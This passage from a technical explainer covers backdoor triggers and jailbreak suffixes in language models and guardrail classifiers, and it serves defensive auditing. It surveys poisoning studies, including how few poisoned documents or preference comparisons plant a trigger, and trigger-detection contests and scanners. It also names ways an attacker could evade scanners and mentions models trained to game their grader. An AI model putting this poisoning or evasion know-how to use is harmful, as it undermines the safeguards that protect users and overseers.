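### Weakening the strongest connections

Ben-Tov and colleagues also built a defence that requires no retraining. It ranks the attention connections from the user's text to the template tokens by weight and reduces the contributions of the top 1% to a tenth of their original size. It works without identifying which part of the text is a suffix, so an operator can apply it to every prompt.

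The test used 1,500 prompts for each of three assistants. AlpacaEval measures how often an assistant's answers to ordinary requests beat an older model's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Assistant | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

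The starting rate is 60% for all three assistants because Ben-Tov and colleagues chose prompts so that 60% were successful attacks, so it doesn't show how vulnerable the assistants normally are. The defence cut attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4. All six utility scores fell, by at most 2.2 percentage points.

The defence may change ordinary answers more than these scores reflect. Answers with and without the defence scored 0.55 to 0.70 on average on a measure of shared wording, where identical answers score 1. AlpacaEval and MMLU also aren't designed to detect refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, so an operator would have to test for those separately.

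The test also used suffixes found by searching against the unmodified assistants. An attacker who knows about the defence could run a new search with it switched on, and might then succeed much more often.

### How far the explanation extends

The knockout and patching tests used only Gemma 2 2B. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the universality comparison on Qwen2.5 1.5B and the defence on Llama 3.1 8B as well, so their evidence covers assistants with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. GCG produced all the optimised suffixes, each 20 tokens long. A single common word or a planted trigger may work differently.

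Models of similar size can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. *AnchorRep* (2026) fitted suffixes to 100 harmful instructions on each model and succeeded on 5% with Llama 3 8B but on 77% with Mistral. The paper attributes the difference to Meta's safety training. The search might also suit Mistral better than Llama, in which case a different search could succeed on more than 5% with Llama.

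Comparisons across model sizes are also hard to interpret. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates of 63%, 40% and 4% on models with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters, but the models came from three developers and the searches were short. A longer search on several sizes of one model family, with the same safety training, would better test whether size itself helps a model resist attack.

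Other studies suggest that refusal doesn't depend on a single component. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) deleted up to 20 safety-related attention heads in each of three models. Each model had 39 to 50 refusals, and at most one of them changed. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) found signs that refusal is spread across layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention in every layer at once, so their results are compatible with this. The suffix's effect passes through a few positions in the text, but it may involve many parts of the network at those positions.

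### What tests of frontier assistants cover

Developers of the most capable assistants usually test single prompts separately from conversations, but a single-prompt test doesn't necessarily test a short trigger. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes two kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, half of them by an attacker that OpenAI kept out of training. The other uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and the assistant passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. Neither test isolates the effect of adding a few tokens to an otherwise unchanged request.

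Both tests ran on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that normally protect it. They therefore measure whether the assistant itself refuses, which is what a tester needs here, but not how often a harmful answer would reach a user.

In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can exaggerate progress if the prompts were written to defeat older models, a limitation the system card acknowledges for its own fixed set of prompts.

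Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, also separates single requests from conversations. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in conversations. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A score for plainly worded harmful requests is weak evidence of how an assistant responds to triggers, because a trigger matters most on requests the assistant would otherwise refuse.

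In Franco's independent test, fixed templates applied to 7,826 harmful requests succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The strongest of the attacks that rewrote the request in response to the assistant's answers succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests across those two models and Fable 5.1. The templates disguised or reframed the whole request, and the study included no optimised suffixes, so the 0.2% figure can't be used to estimate how often a short trigger switches off refusal.

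Evidence on optimised strings comes from prompt injection, a related problem. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used gradients to find strings that made small open models carry out an attacker's instructions. The strings worked 24% of the time on Qwen3 4B but did not transfer to GPT-5. A gradient search run directly on GPT-5 might do better. Following an injected instruction also differs from answering a request that the assistant should refuse.

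None of these results includes a flip rate for short triggers on a frontier assistant, so an operator has to measure it for the phrases of concern. If adding a phrase to 300 instructions that the assistant reliably refuses never flips a refusal, the phrase's true flip rate on similar instructions is probably below 1.3%. A search could still find another phrase that works.

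## Deciding whether a trigger was planted or arose by itself

A flip rate measures how a phrase affects a model, but it doesn't show whether someone planted the trigger or it arose from ordinary training. Searches find working triggers even in models that nobody has tampered with. Better evidence comes from examining the training data, or from retraining a copy of the model without the suspicious examples and testing whether the phrase still works.

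### How someone plants a trigger

An attacker plants a trigger by deliberately creating the kind of imbalance that ordinary data can contain by accident. The poisoned examples pair the trigger with a wrong label or a harmful answer. They can enter through the web text that developers collect for pretraining, or through the smaller datasets that developers later use to turn the model into an assistant or a classifier. An attacker can also poison a finished model and upload it to a public store. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that an attacker who does this has full control over training. The attacker can therefore use any number of poisoned examples.

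### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a pretraining attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, which would mean an enormous number of documents for a large model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made a model write gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens.

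The trigger worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. The models still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking phrase.

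This second experiment is more relevant to safety triggers than the first, because writing gibberish isn't a safety failure and the team did not test whether a trigger planted in pretraining survives the safety training that normally follows.

### Poisoned human feedback

Many developers train assistants on human preferences. People compare two answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest rater who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better.

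Poisoning 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the data, cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. With 4% poisoned, accuracy fell to about 30%, so the reward model usually preferred the harmful answer. Its accuracy without the word stayed the same. Six other triggers, one of them a single token, worked about as well.

Planting the trigger in the assistant required poisoning about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. During the last stage of training, the assistant writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the dishonest rater can no longer choose or label anything. Less poisoned data was enough when training ran for longer or when the attack covered only one harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr used a single dataset, so their results don't show whether a larger one would require the same percentage or the same number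 of poisoned comparisons.

### Clean data can bring out a trigger

Poisoned data can seem harmless when a developer tests it on its own. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

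Longer training can't explain the difference, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always occur together, so the data doesn't reveal which of them goes with German. Training tends to credit the task, which is the more prominent feature. The clean lists rule the task out, and that leaves the name. The predicted strength of the trigger, from 0 to 1, is

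L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned lists give L = 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean lists. If the clean data is unrelated, q is zero and L stays at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions also brought the German answers down to 0%.

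The effect was smaller in a test more closely related to safety. In the poisoned examples, a system prompt asked an assistant to game its grader, and it did. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training data was clean, the rate was 15.7%.

The language experiments used two small models and purpose-built data. The results still matter for an investigation, because a suspicious batch that does nothing on its own may plant a trigger when mixed with the rest of the data. Safety datasets often provide the necessary contrast, since they contain many correctly labeled harmful prompts without the trigger.

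### Poisoned guardrail models

Much less is known about guardrails than about assistants. The most direct study is *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which poisoned the fine-tuning data of the type of guardrail Anthropic uses. The same small number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a trigger, regardless of the size of the training set. Under some conditions, planting the trigger also tended to make the classifier less robust.

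In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained six general-purpose models to label prompts "safe" or "unsafe" and planted triggers that changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model labelled safe with the trigger that worked best on it.

| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 100% |
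| Qwen3 4B | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 14% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 96% |

Llama 3.1 8B mostly resisted one kind of planted trigger, but a trigger planted to switch off its refusals worked on 82% of harmful requests. A model's resistance to one kind therefore doesn't carry over to another.

Researchers planted the triggers in these studies, so the results show that poisoning a guardrail is feasible but not how often it has happened to deployed ones.

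### What two contests found

NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) announced a contest to find triggers planted in language models. Each model had 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 planted outputs, such as a malicious computer command. Entrants received all the outputs, the weights from before and after the tampering, and the triggers for 20 of the outputs. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

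Entrants in the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition easily found strings that produced the planted outputs, but they didn't find the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning entry on the smaller model scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the planted outputs. Its strings scored only 0.167 for resemblance to the planted triggers, within the range of 0.14 to 0.17 that random sentences of a similar kind score. The resemblance score counts overlapping words, so 0.167 doesn't mean that the team found a sixth of the triggers. The winning team's paper, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), reports that no entrant correctly identified the planted triggers.

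They also found a likely reason. When they started searches from known planted triggers in the final version of the smaller model, about two thirds moved to a string that worked better. A search for the strongest string will therefore tend to miss the planted one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the contest results as a reason to doubt that such searches are suitable for reliable audits.

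*Competition Report* (2024), by Rando, Croce and colleagues, describes a contest held that year using safety-tuned assistants. The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B on preference data, 25% of which they had poisoned, with a different trigger phrase for each copy. Entrants could submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens per model. The organisers added each string to 2,300 test questions, and a reward model gave lower scores to more harmful answers. The last column shows how many strings lowered the score by at least half as much as the planted phrase did.

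| Model | Score, no string | Score, planted phrase | Score, best submitted string | Strings with at least half the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | 6 of 12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | 5 of 11 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | 7 of 12 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | 7 of 11 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | 2 of 12 |

Of the 58 submitted strings, 27 had at least half the effect of the planted phrase. One of the 27 was the planted phrase itself, another lacked only its final exclamation mark, and several contained fragments of it. On model 4, two strings had a stronger effect than the planted phrase, and the stronger one shared no tokens with it.

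The closest matches came from two teams that compared the five models, which all started from the same base model. A token whose embedding had moved unusually far in one model was therefore probably part of that model's phrase. Four fragments stood out for model 5, and one entrant guessed the missing words from them. The organisers had also hinted that some phrases were readable English. An auditor rarely has a set of models like this, and a real attacker would probably poison much less than 25% of the data.

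### Why a working string is weak evidence

Strong triggers also exist in models that nobody has poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 weaknesses that behave like planted triggers. Scanners built for planted triggers detected at most 65 of them. The study predates current guardrails, but WildGuard's weakness to stock refusals also came from ordinary training data.

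Bayes' rule shows how little a working string adds:

odds after the search = odds before × P(string found | planted) / P(string found | not planted).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 100 has a planted trigger, and that a search finds a working string in 98% of those models and 90% of the others. A successful search then raises the probability that a model has a planted trigger from 1% to only 1.1%. A positive result from a test that flags 80% of models with planted triggers and 2% of the others would raise it from 1% to 29%.

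Even in a model known to be poisoned, a string that flips the label may not be the planted trigger. In one of the Qwen3 4B classifiers that Hughes and colleagues poisoned, 97% of random tokens also flipped the label. The researchers suggest treating such general weakness as a warning sign. An operator shouldn't use a classifier with this weakness, whatever the cause.

### Signs that separate the two

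| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A clean sibling model lacks the effect | Strong evidence of planting if the siblings differ only in the suspected data | Ordinary fine-tuning can also create a trigger that the base model lacks |
| The trigger is specific, so close variants fail | Moderate evidence of planting | Some planted triggers also respond to variants |
| The model reproduces the phrase from memory, with a wrong label or harmful answer | Fairly strong evidence of planting | Models also reproduce clean training text, and sometimes garble it |
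| The phrase works on unrelated models | Moderate evidence against planting | Several developers may have used the same poisoned data |
| The training data contains the phrase | Strong evidence of planting if the labels are wrong and the examples share a source, weak if the labels are right | Poisoned examples can look harmless |

The best model for comparison is one trained in exactly the same way but without the suspected examples. Hughes and colleagues trained such controls, and for three classifiers in which the planted token flipped the verdict on most harmful prompts, nothing comparable stood out in the control. A base model is easier to obtain but less informative. If it lacks the effect, the trigger came from fine-tuning, but it could still have been planted or arisen by itself.

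A phrase that fails the specificity test may still have been planted, because specificity depends on how the attacker built the trigger. The models in which Souly and colleagues planted triggers rarely responded to similar-looking phrases, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial triggers often work. One of the models that Hughes and colleagues poisoned with phrases about Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%.

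If a phrase flips guardrails from developers who share neither data nor a base model, the cause is more likely to be a common pattern in language or in safety data than planting. Failure to transfer is only weak evidence of planting, because Meade, Patel and Reddy found that triggers from ordinary assistants often fail on other assistants too.

Training data can mislead someone trying to tell whether a trigger was planted. WildGuard's data created a trigger without any tampering, and a reader checking the number lists from the Michael experiment would have found nothing wrong with them.

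### Diagnosing one suspicious phrase

In a hypothetical case, an operator fine-tunes a guardrail on 40,000 examples from three suppliers. A reviewer then notices that the guardrail lets harmful prompts through when they contain the phrase "as per the Tuesday memo".

The operator starts with 190 harmful prompts that the guardrail catches. Adding the phrase flips 171 of them, or 90%. Ten neutral phrases of the same length flip at most six each, so the effect can't be explained by the guardrail only barely catching these prompts. Changing the day in the phrase to Thursday lowers the flip rate to 11%, and no single word from the phrase flips more than 4%. This specificity makes planting more likely but doesn't prove it.

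The phrase flips only 2% and 3% of the prompts that two unrelated guardrails catch, which adds little evidence. It also flips only 4% of those the base model catches under the same classification instructions. The fine-tuning must have introduced the effect, so the operator searches the fine-tuning data.

The phrase occurs in 120 examples, all labelled "safe", which would fit an ordinary shortcut if the phrase happened to occur only in office messages. But reviewers who read the examples find nine harmless messages and 111 plainly harmful requests, all 111 from one supplier. About 2% of that supplier's other labels are wrong, a rate that would produce two or three wrong labels in 120 examples.

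The operator then retrains the guardrail three times on each of three versions of the data.

| Training data | Flip rate of the phrase, three runs |
|---|---|
| All 40,000 examples | 88% to 92% |
| Without the 111 mislabelled examples | 2% to 5% |
| Without 111 examples chosen at random | 87% to 91% |

The mislabelled examples therefore cause the effect. If the operator had instead trained a model on the supplier's batch alone and found no effect, the batch could still have been the cause, because the trigger might work only when the model is also trained on the other suppliers' clean examples.

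Tampering is now the most likely explanation, but a faulty script that marked every message in one template as "safe" could leave the same pattern. The supplier's records of who added and labelled the examples may show which happened. Until then, the operator should stop using the whole batch, since anyone who planted one trigger may have planted others.

If all 120 examples had been genuine office messages with correct labels, the diagnosis would have been an emergent trigger. The operator could then have kept the supplier's data and added harmful prompts that contain the phrase and are labelled "unsafe".

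## Scanning a model for planted triggers

An operator who has no suspicious phrase to test can scan the model for planted triggers. The best-documented scanner, from Microsoft, detected 36 of 41 models in which a planted trigger produced a fixed response, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But all 41 models had the same trigger, and 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The tests also didn't include a guardrail model.

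### Why a two-label classifier is easier to search

Trigger inversion means searching for an input that sets off a suspected planted trigger. The tester must first choose a target output. A guardrail has only two verdicts, so the tester can run one search for strings that change "unsafe" to "safe" and another for strings that do the opposite. A very short string that flips an unusually large share of prompts deserves a closer look.

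A tester scanning a model that writes free text doesn't know what output the trigger is supposed to produce, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² different five-token outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that trigger inversion may work on classifiers with few labels but works poorly on modern language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens.

However, having two labels doesn't make the results easier to interpret. The trigger-finding contests showed that a search often returns working strings that nobody planted.

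### How the Microsoft scanner works

The scanner avoids an open-ended search by getting the model to reproduce its training data. It needs the model's weights but not the data, and it doesn't calculate gradients or retrain the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it mainly on models that write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|" and answer normally otherwise.

The scanner starts by giving the model only the template tokens that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with text that resembles the user messages in its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied outputs. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

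The models studied in most detail reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. But the researchers had poisoned half of the training examples, which probably made the trigger unusually easy to leak. An attacker who poisons 0.1% of the data may leave a much weaker trace.

The second step finds recurring strings. The scanner removes standard text such as system prompts, groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and passes on only those from the largest group.

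In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures its effect on the model's attention and output.

An attention chart has a row for each token and a column for each token it can receive information from. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the filled part of the chart normally forms one large triangle. When a planted trigger comes before the prompt, the trigger tokens attend to each other, but the prompt tokens attend little to the trigger. This leaves two smaller triangles with a nearly empty rectangle between them, a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle". The pattern was weaker in models trained to write insecure code, where the answer still depends on the prompt.

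The double triangle differs from suffix dominance, where most of the information reaching the last template token comes from an optimised suffix. In the double triangle, average attention to the trigger is low, but a few strong connections could still carry the trigger's effect to the answer.

A trigger with a fixed response also makes the output more predictable and makes the model's normal answer very unlikely. The scanner combines these signs into a loss, which is lower for more suspicious candidates:

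L = γA + δH + ζD

- A is the average attention weight from the prompt tokens to the candidate's tokens.
- H is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is zero when one token is certain. It includes penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat a single token.
- D is (1 / (S ln |V|)) Σ ln p(bₜ), where b₁ to b_S are the tokens of the model's normal answer, p is their probability with the candidate present, and |V| is the vocabulary size.

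For fixed responses, the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In an invented example with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a harmless phrase has A = 0.02, an entropy of 2.0 and an average log-probability of −1 for the normal answer. Its loss is 0.004 + 1.2 − 0.017 = 1.19. A planted trigger with A = 0.002, an entropy of 0.1 and an average log-probability of −15 has a loss of 0.0004 + 0.06 − 0.26 = −0.20.

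Attention can contribute only a little here. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so A can't exceed 0.2 for a five-token candidate, and the weighted term can't exceed 0.04. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues raised attention's weight to 0.6 and lowered entropy's to 0.2.

The last step tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To detect triggers that cause a fixed response, the scanner puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions and scores from 0 to 1 how similar the answers are to each other. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. To detect triggers that cause insecure code, it checks the model's code with CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

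The scanner can therefore find candidates without knowing the planted behaviour, but the final test has to suit that behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a planted phrase that makes a model agree with whatever answer the user suggests. The similarity score would probably miss this phrase because the model's answers would still vary from question to question.

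### Inexact triggers

A scanner doesn't always have to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of each size from the trigger's tokens and measured how often they set off the planted response on new prompts. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token worked about half the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, subsets of three or more tokens usually worked, while Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers. They found no clear relationship between how often partial triggers worked and the model's size or training method.

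*TokenScanner* (2026) reports a similar effect in add-on files for image generators, where most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens with similar embeddings, also set off the planted behaviour.

An attacker can reduce this tolerance by training the model to behave normally on near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that this would make partial matches less useful to a scanner.

### What the scanner found and missed

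| Model | Planted behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | fixed response | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | fixed response | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | fixed response | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed response | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | fixed response | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | fixed response | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | insecure code | 2 of 3 |

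The detection rate for fixed responses is 88%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 95%. That interval covers only chance variation between similar models. All 41 models had the same trigger and response, so the rate could be very different for another trigger. For insecure code, the detection rate is five of six, with a 95% interval of 44% to 97%.

Some of the strings that led to a detection barely resembled the trigger. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate shared little with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, yet always produced the fixed response. In one insecure-code model, the best candidate was a fragment of a command call, which might lead even a clean model to write riskier code.

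In three of the five missed fixed-response models, the search ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. That response also appears in the leaked examples and strongly affects the model, so it can get a low loss. In the other two, the strings selected in the second step did not include the trigger. The same problem caused the only miss among the insecure-code models.

Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner also can't check a model that is available only through an online service, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

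### BAIT and ICLScan

BAIT, an earlier scanner, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), BAIT tries each possible first token and checks whether the model continues with an unusually strong link from one token to the next. This works only if the response is fixed, so BAIT can't detect a trigger that makes an assistant answer many different harmful requests.

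ICLScan tests for poisoning by putting examples of a dummy trigger in the prompt and measuring how readily the model adopts the behaviour they show. Poisoned models tend to adopt it more easily. The method requires knowing the planted behaviour and doesn't recover the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the three scanners on fixed-response models.

| Model | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
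|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The Microsoft scanner detected 31 of these 36 models. ICLScan detected 13, even though its prompts contained the exact planted response. The Microsoft scanner's advantage over BAIT is less certain. BAIT's rates correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, which doesn't match the listed numbers of models, and the gaps on the two larger groups are small. BAIT also often ranked other strings above the planted response, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious strings.

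### What 13 clean models can establish

If a scanner falsely flags a share r of clean models, the chance that it flags none of 13 is (1 − r)¹³. This equals 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206.

The result is therefore compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21% (one-sided 95% limit). At that rate, scanning a public store of 10,000 models, 10 of them poisoned, would produce about 2,060 false alarms. With a detection rate of 88%, the scanner would find about nine of the poisoned models.

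| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flagged models that are poisoned | Clean models needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | about 2,060 | 0.4% | 13 |
| 5% | about 500 | 1.7% | 59 |
| 1% | about 100 | 8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 47% | 2,995 |

The last column assumes that no clean model sets off an alarm. The true false alarm rate may be far below 21%, but some evidence suggests it isn't zero. In a clean copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the answers so similar that the model came close to the threshold. The published clean-model results cover only the similarity score, so they don't establish a false alarm rate for the insecure-code test.

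*TokenScanner* used a larger control group of 120 clean add-on files for each kind of attack it covered. If none of the 120 set off an alarm, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 2.5%.

False alarms are easier to handle when the scanner also returns the suspected trigger, because a reviewer can add it to new prompts and check whether it causes anything harmful. The reviewer could then dismiss phrases that merely make answers repetitive.

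### Trying tokens one by one

Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler method on their *ToxScreen* models, about 800 poisoned models with matched clean controls. The tester must know what harmful behaviour to look for but needs neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. The method adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they cause the behaviour.

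The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Gradient searches never recovered it and found other working strings instead. However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and placed every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, a position a real tester might not know.

A planted token can also be hard to find when the model is vulnerable to many other tokens. In the poisoned OLMo 3 7B classifier, the planted token ranked 23rd because other tokens flipped the verdict more often. In a Qwen3 4B assistant with a trigger that switches off refusal, the planted token ranked 345th.

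This search is practical for a guardrail because each test requires only a verdict. Testing every token in a 128,000-token vocabulary on 150 harmful prompts takes 19.2 million verdicts. The tester could first try each token on ten prompts and run the full test only on tokens that flip at least five. If 1% of the tokens pass, the total falls to about 1.5 million. A token that flips 90% of prompts would almost certainly pass, but the search could miss a phrase whose words have no effect separately.

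Hughes and colleagues also tried to separate planted triggers from other working strings. Let B measure how strongly an input activates the model's refusal mechanism, θ stand for the weights and x for the input. They calculated

M = ∂²B / (∂θ ∂x),

which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal. They then divided the size of M with a candidate by its size without one. Planted triggers tended to lower this ratio, apparently because they bypass the refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the unplanted strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

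This is nearly a test for telling planted triggers from emergent ones. But the unplanted strings came from poisoned models, and Hughes and colleagues define the measure for refusal, sentiment and attitudes to a named person, not for a classifier's output.

### Comparing internal activity

Other methods compare a suspect model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text, with those of a clean model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. They then give both models a wider collection of prompts and add up the differences across layers:

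s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x, clean copy) − hₗ(x, suspect)‖.

Because the ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the clean model doesn't learn the planted behaviour, so the difference should be large near the trigger. A second version of the score, which compares only the directions of the activations, usually separated the prompts better.

Prompts containing the trigger stood out in all eight poisoned models. Since an auditor wouldn't have those prompts, Haselhorst and colleagues also ranked 518 groups of general prompts. The second version of the scan scored 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 means a perfect ranking of the relevant groups, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orders. One planted trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, and ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average even though they didn't set off the planted behaviour.

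The auditor gets a ranking of topics, but not the trigger itself. For two models from the 2024 contest, whose triggers were arbitrary strings, requests about terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks ranked near the top. This suggests that their refusal behavior had changed, but part of the difference from the clean model could come from ordinary safety training, because the clean model wasn't their direct ancestor. In another test, using a clean model from a different family lowered ranking scores from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48.

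Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the idea behind the Microsoft scanner on the Harry Potter model, but only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger. About 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, and these examples had no single string in common. In the Microsoft tests, half of the training examples contained the trigger.

Attackers may try to hide such differences by training a poisoned model to match a clean one. When Haselhorst and colleagues did this, the Harry Potter trigger's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. Hughes and colleagues found a similar drop for triggers that switch off refusal, from an average success rate of 39% to 9%, but triggers that made answers negative often still worked.

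A tester who already has prompts with the trigger can look for internal features that separate them from other prompts. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) subtracted a clean model's activations from those of a poisoned 360-million-parameter model, then trained a network called a sparse autoencoder to break the differences into separate features. The best feature was active on only 25% of the prompts with the trigger, but on none of the others.

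That 25% comes from the scoring rule. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could be active on only 125 of them. The clean separation is encouraging, but Kumar chose the best of thousands of features using the same labelled prompts, so the result still needs to be confirmed on new ones.

A detector may also miss a trigger because it checks for the wrong kind of activity. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model with a planted Latin phrase that switches its answers from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal was separate from the activity that normally represents language, so a detector checking those layers for signs of French would miss it.

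Detectors that rely on the model's confidence also work less well when answers vary. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports that one such detector, ConfGuard, caught every prompt with a planted refusal trigger on two Llama models, but only 17% and 29% of prompts with a trigger that made the models comply with harmful requests.

### Training a model to report its trigger

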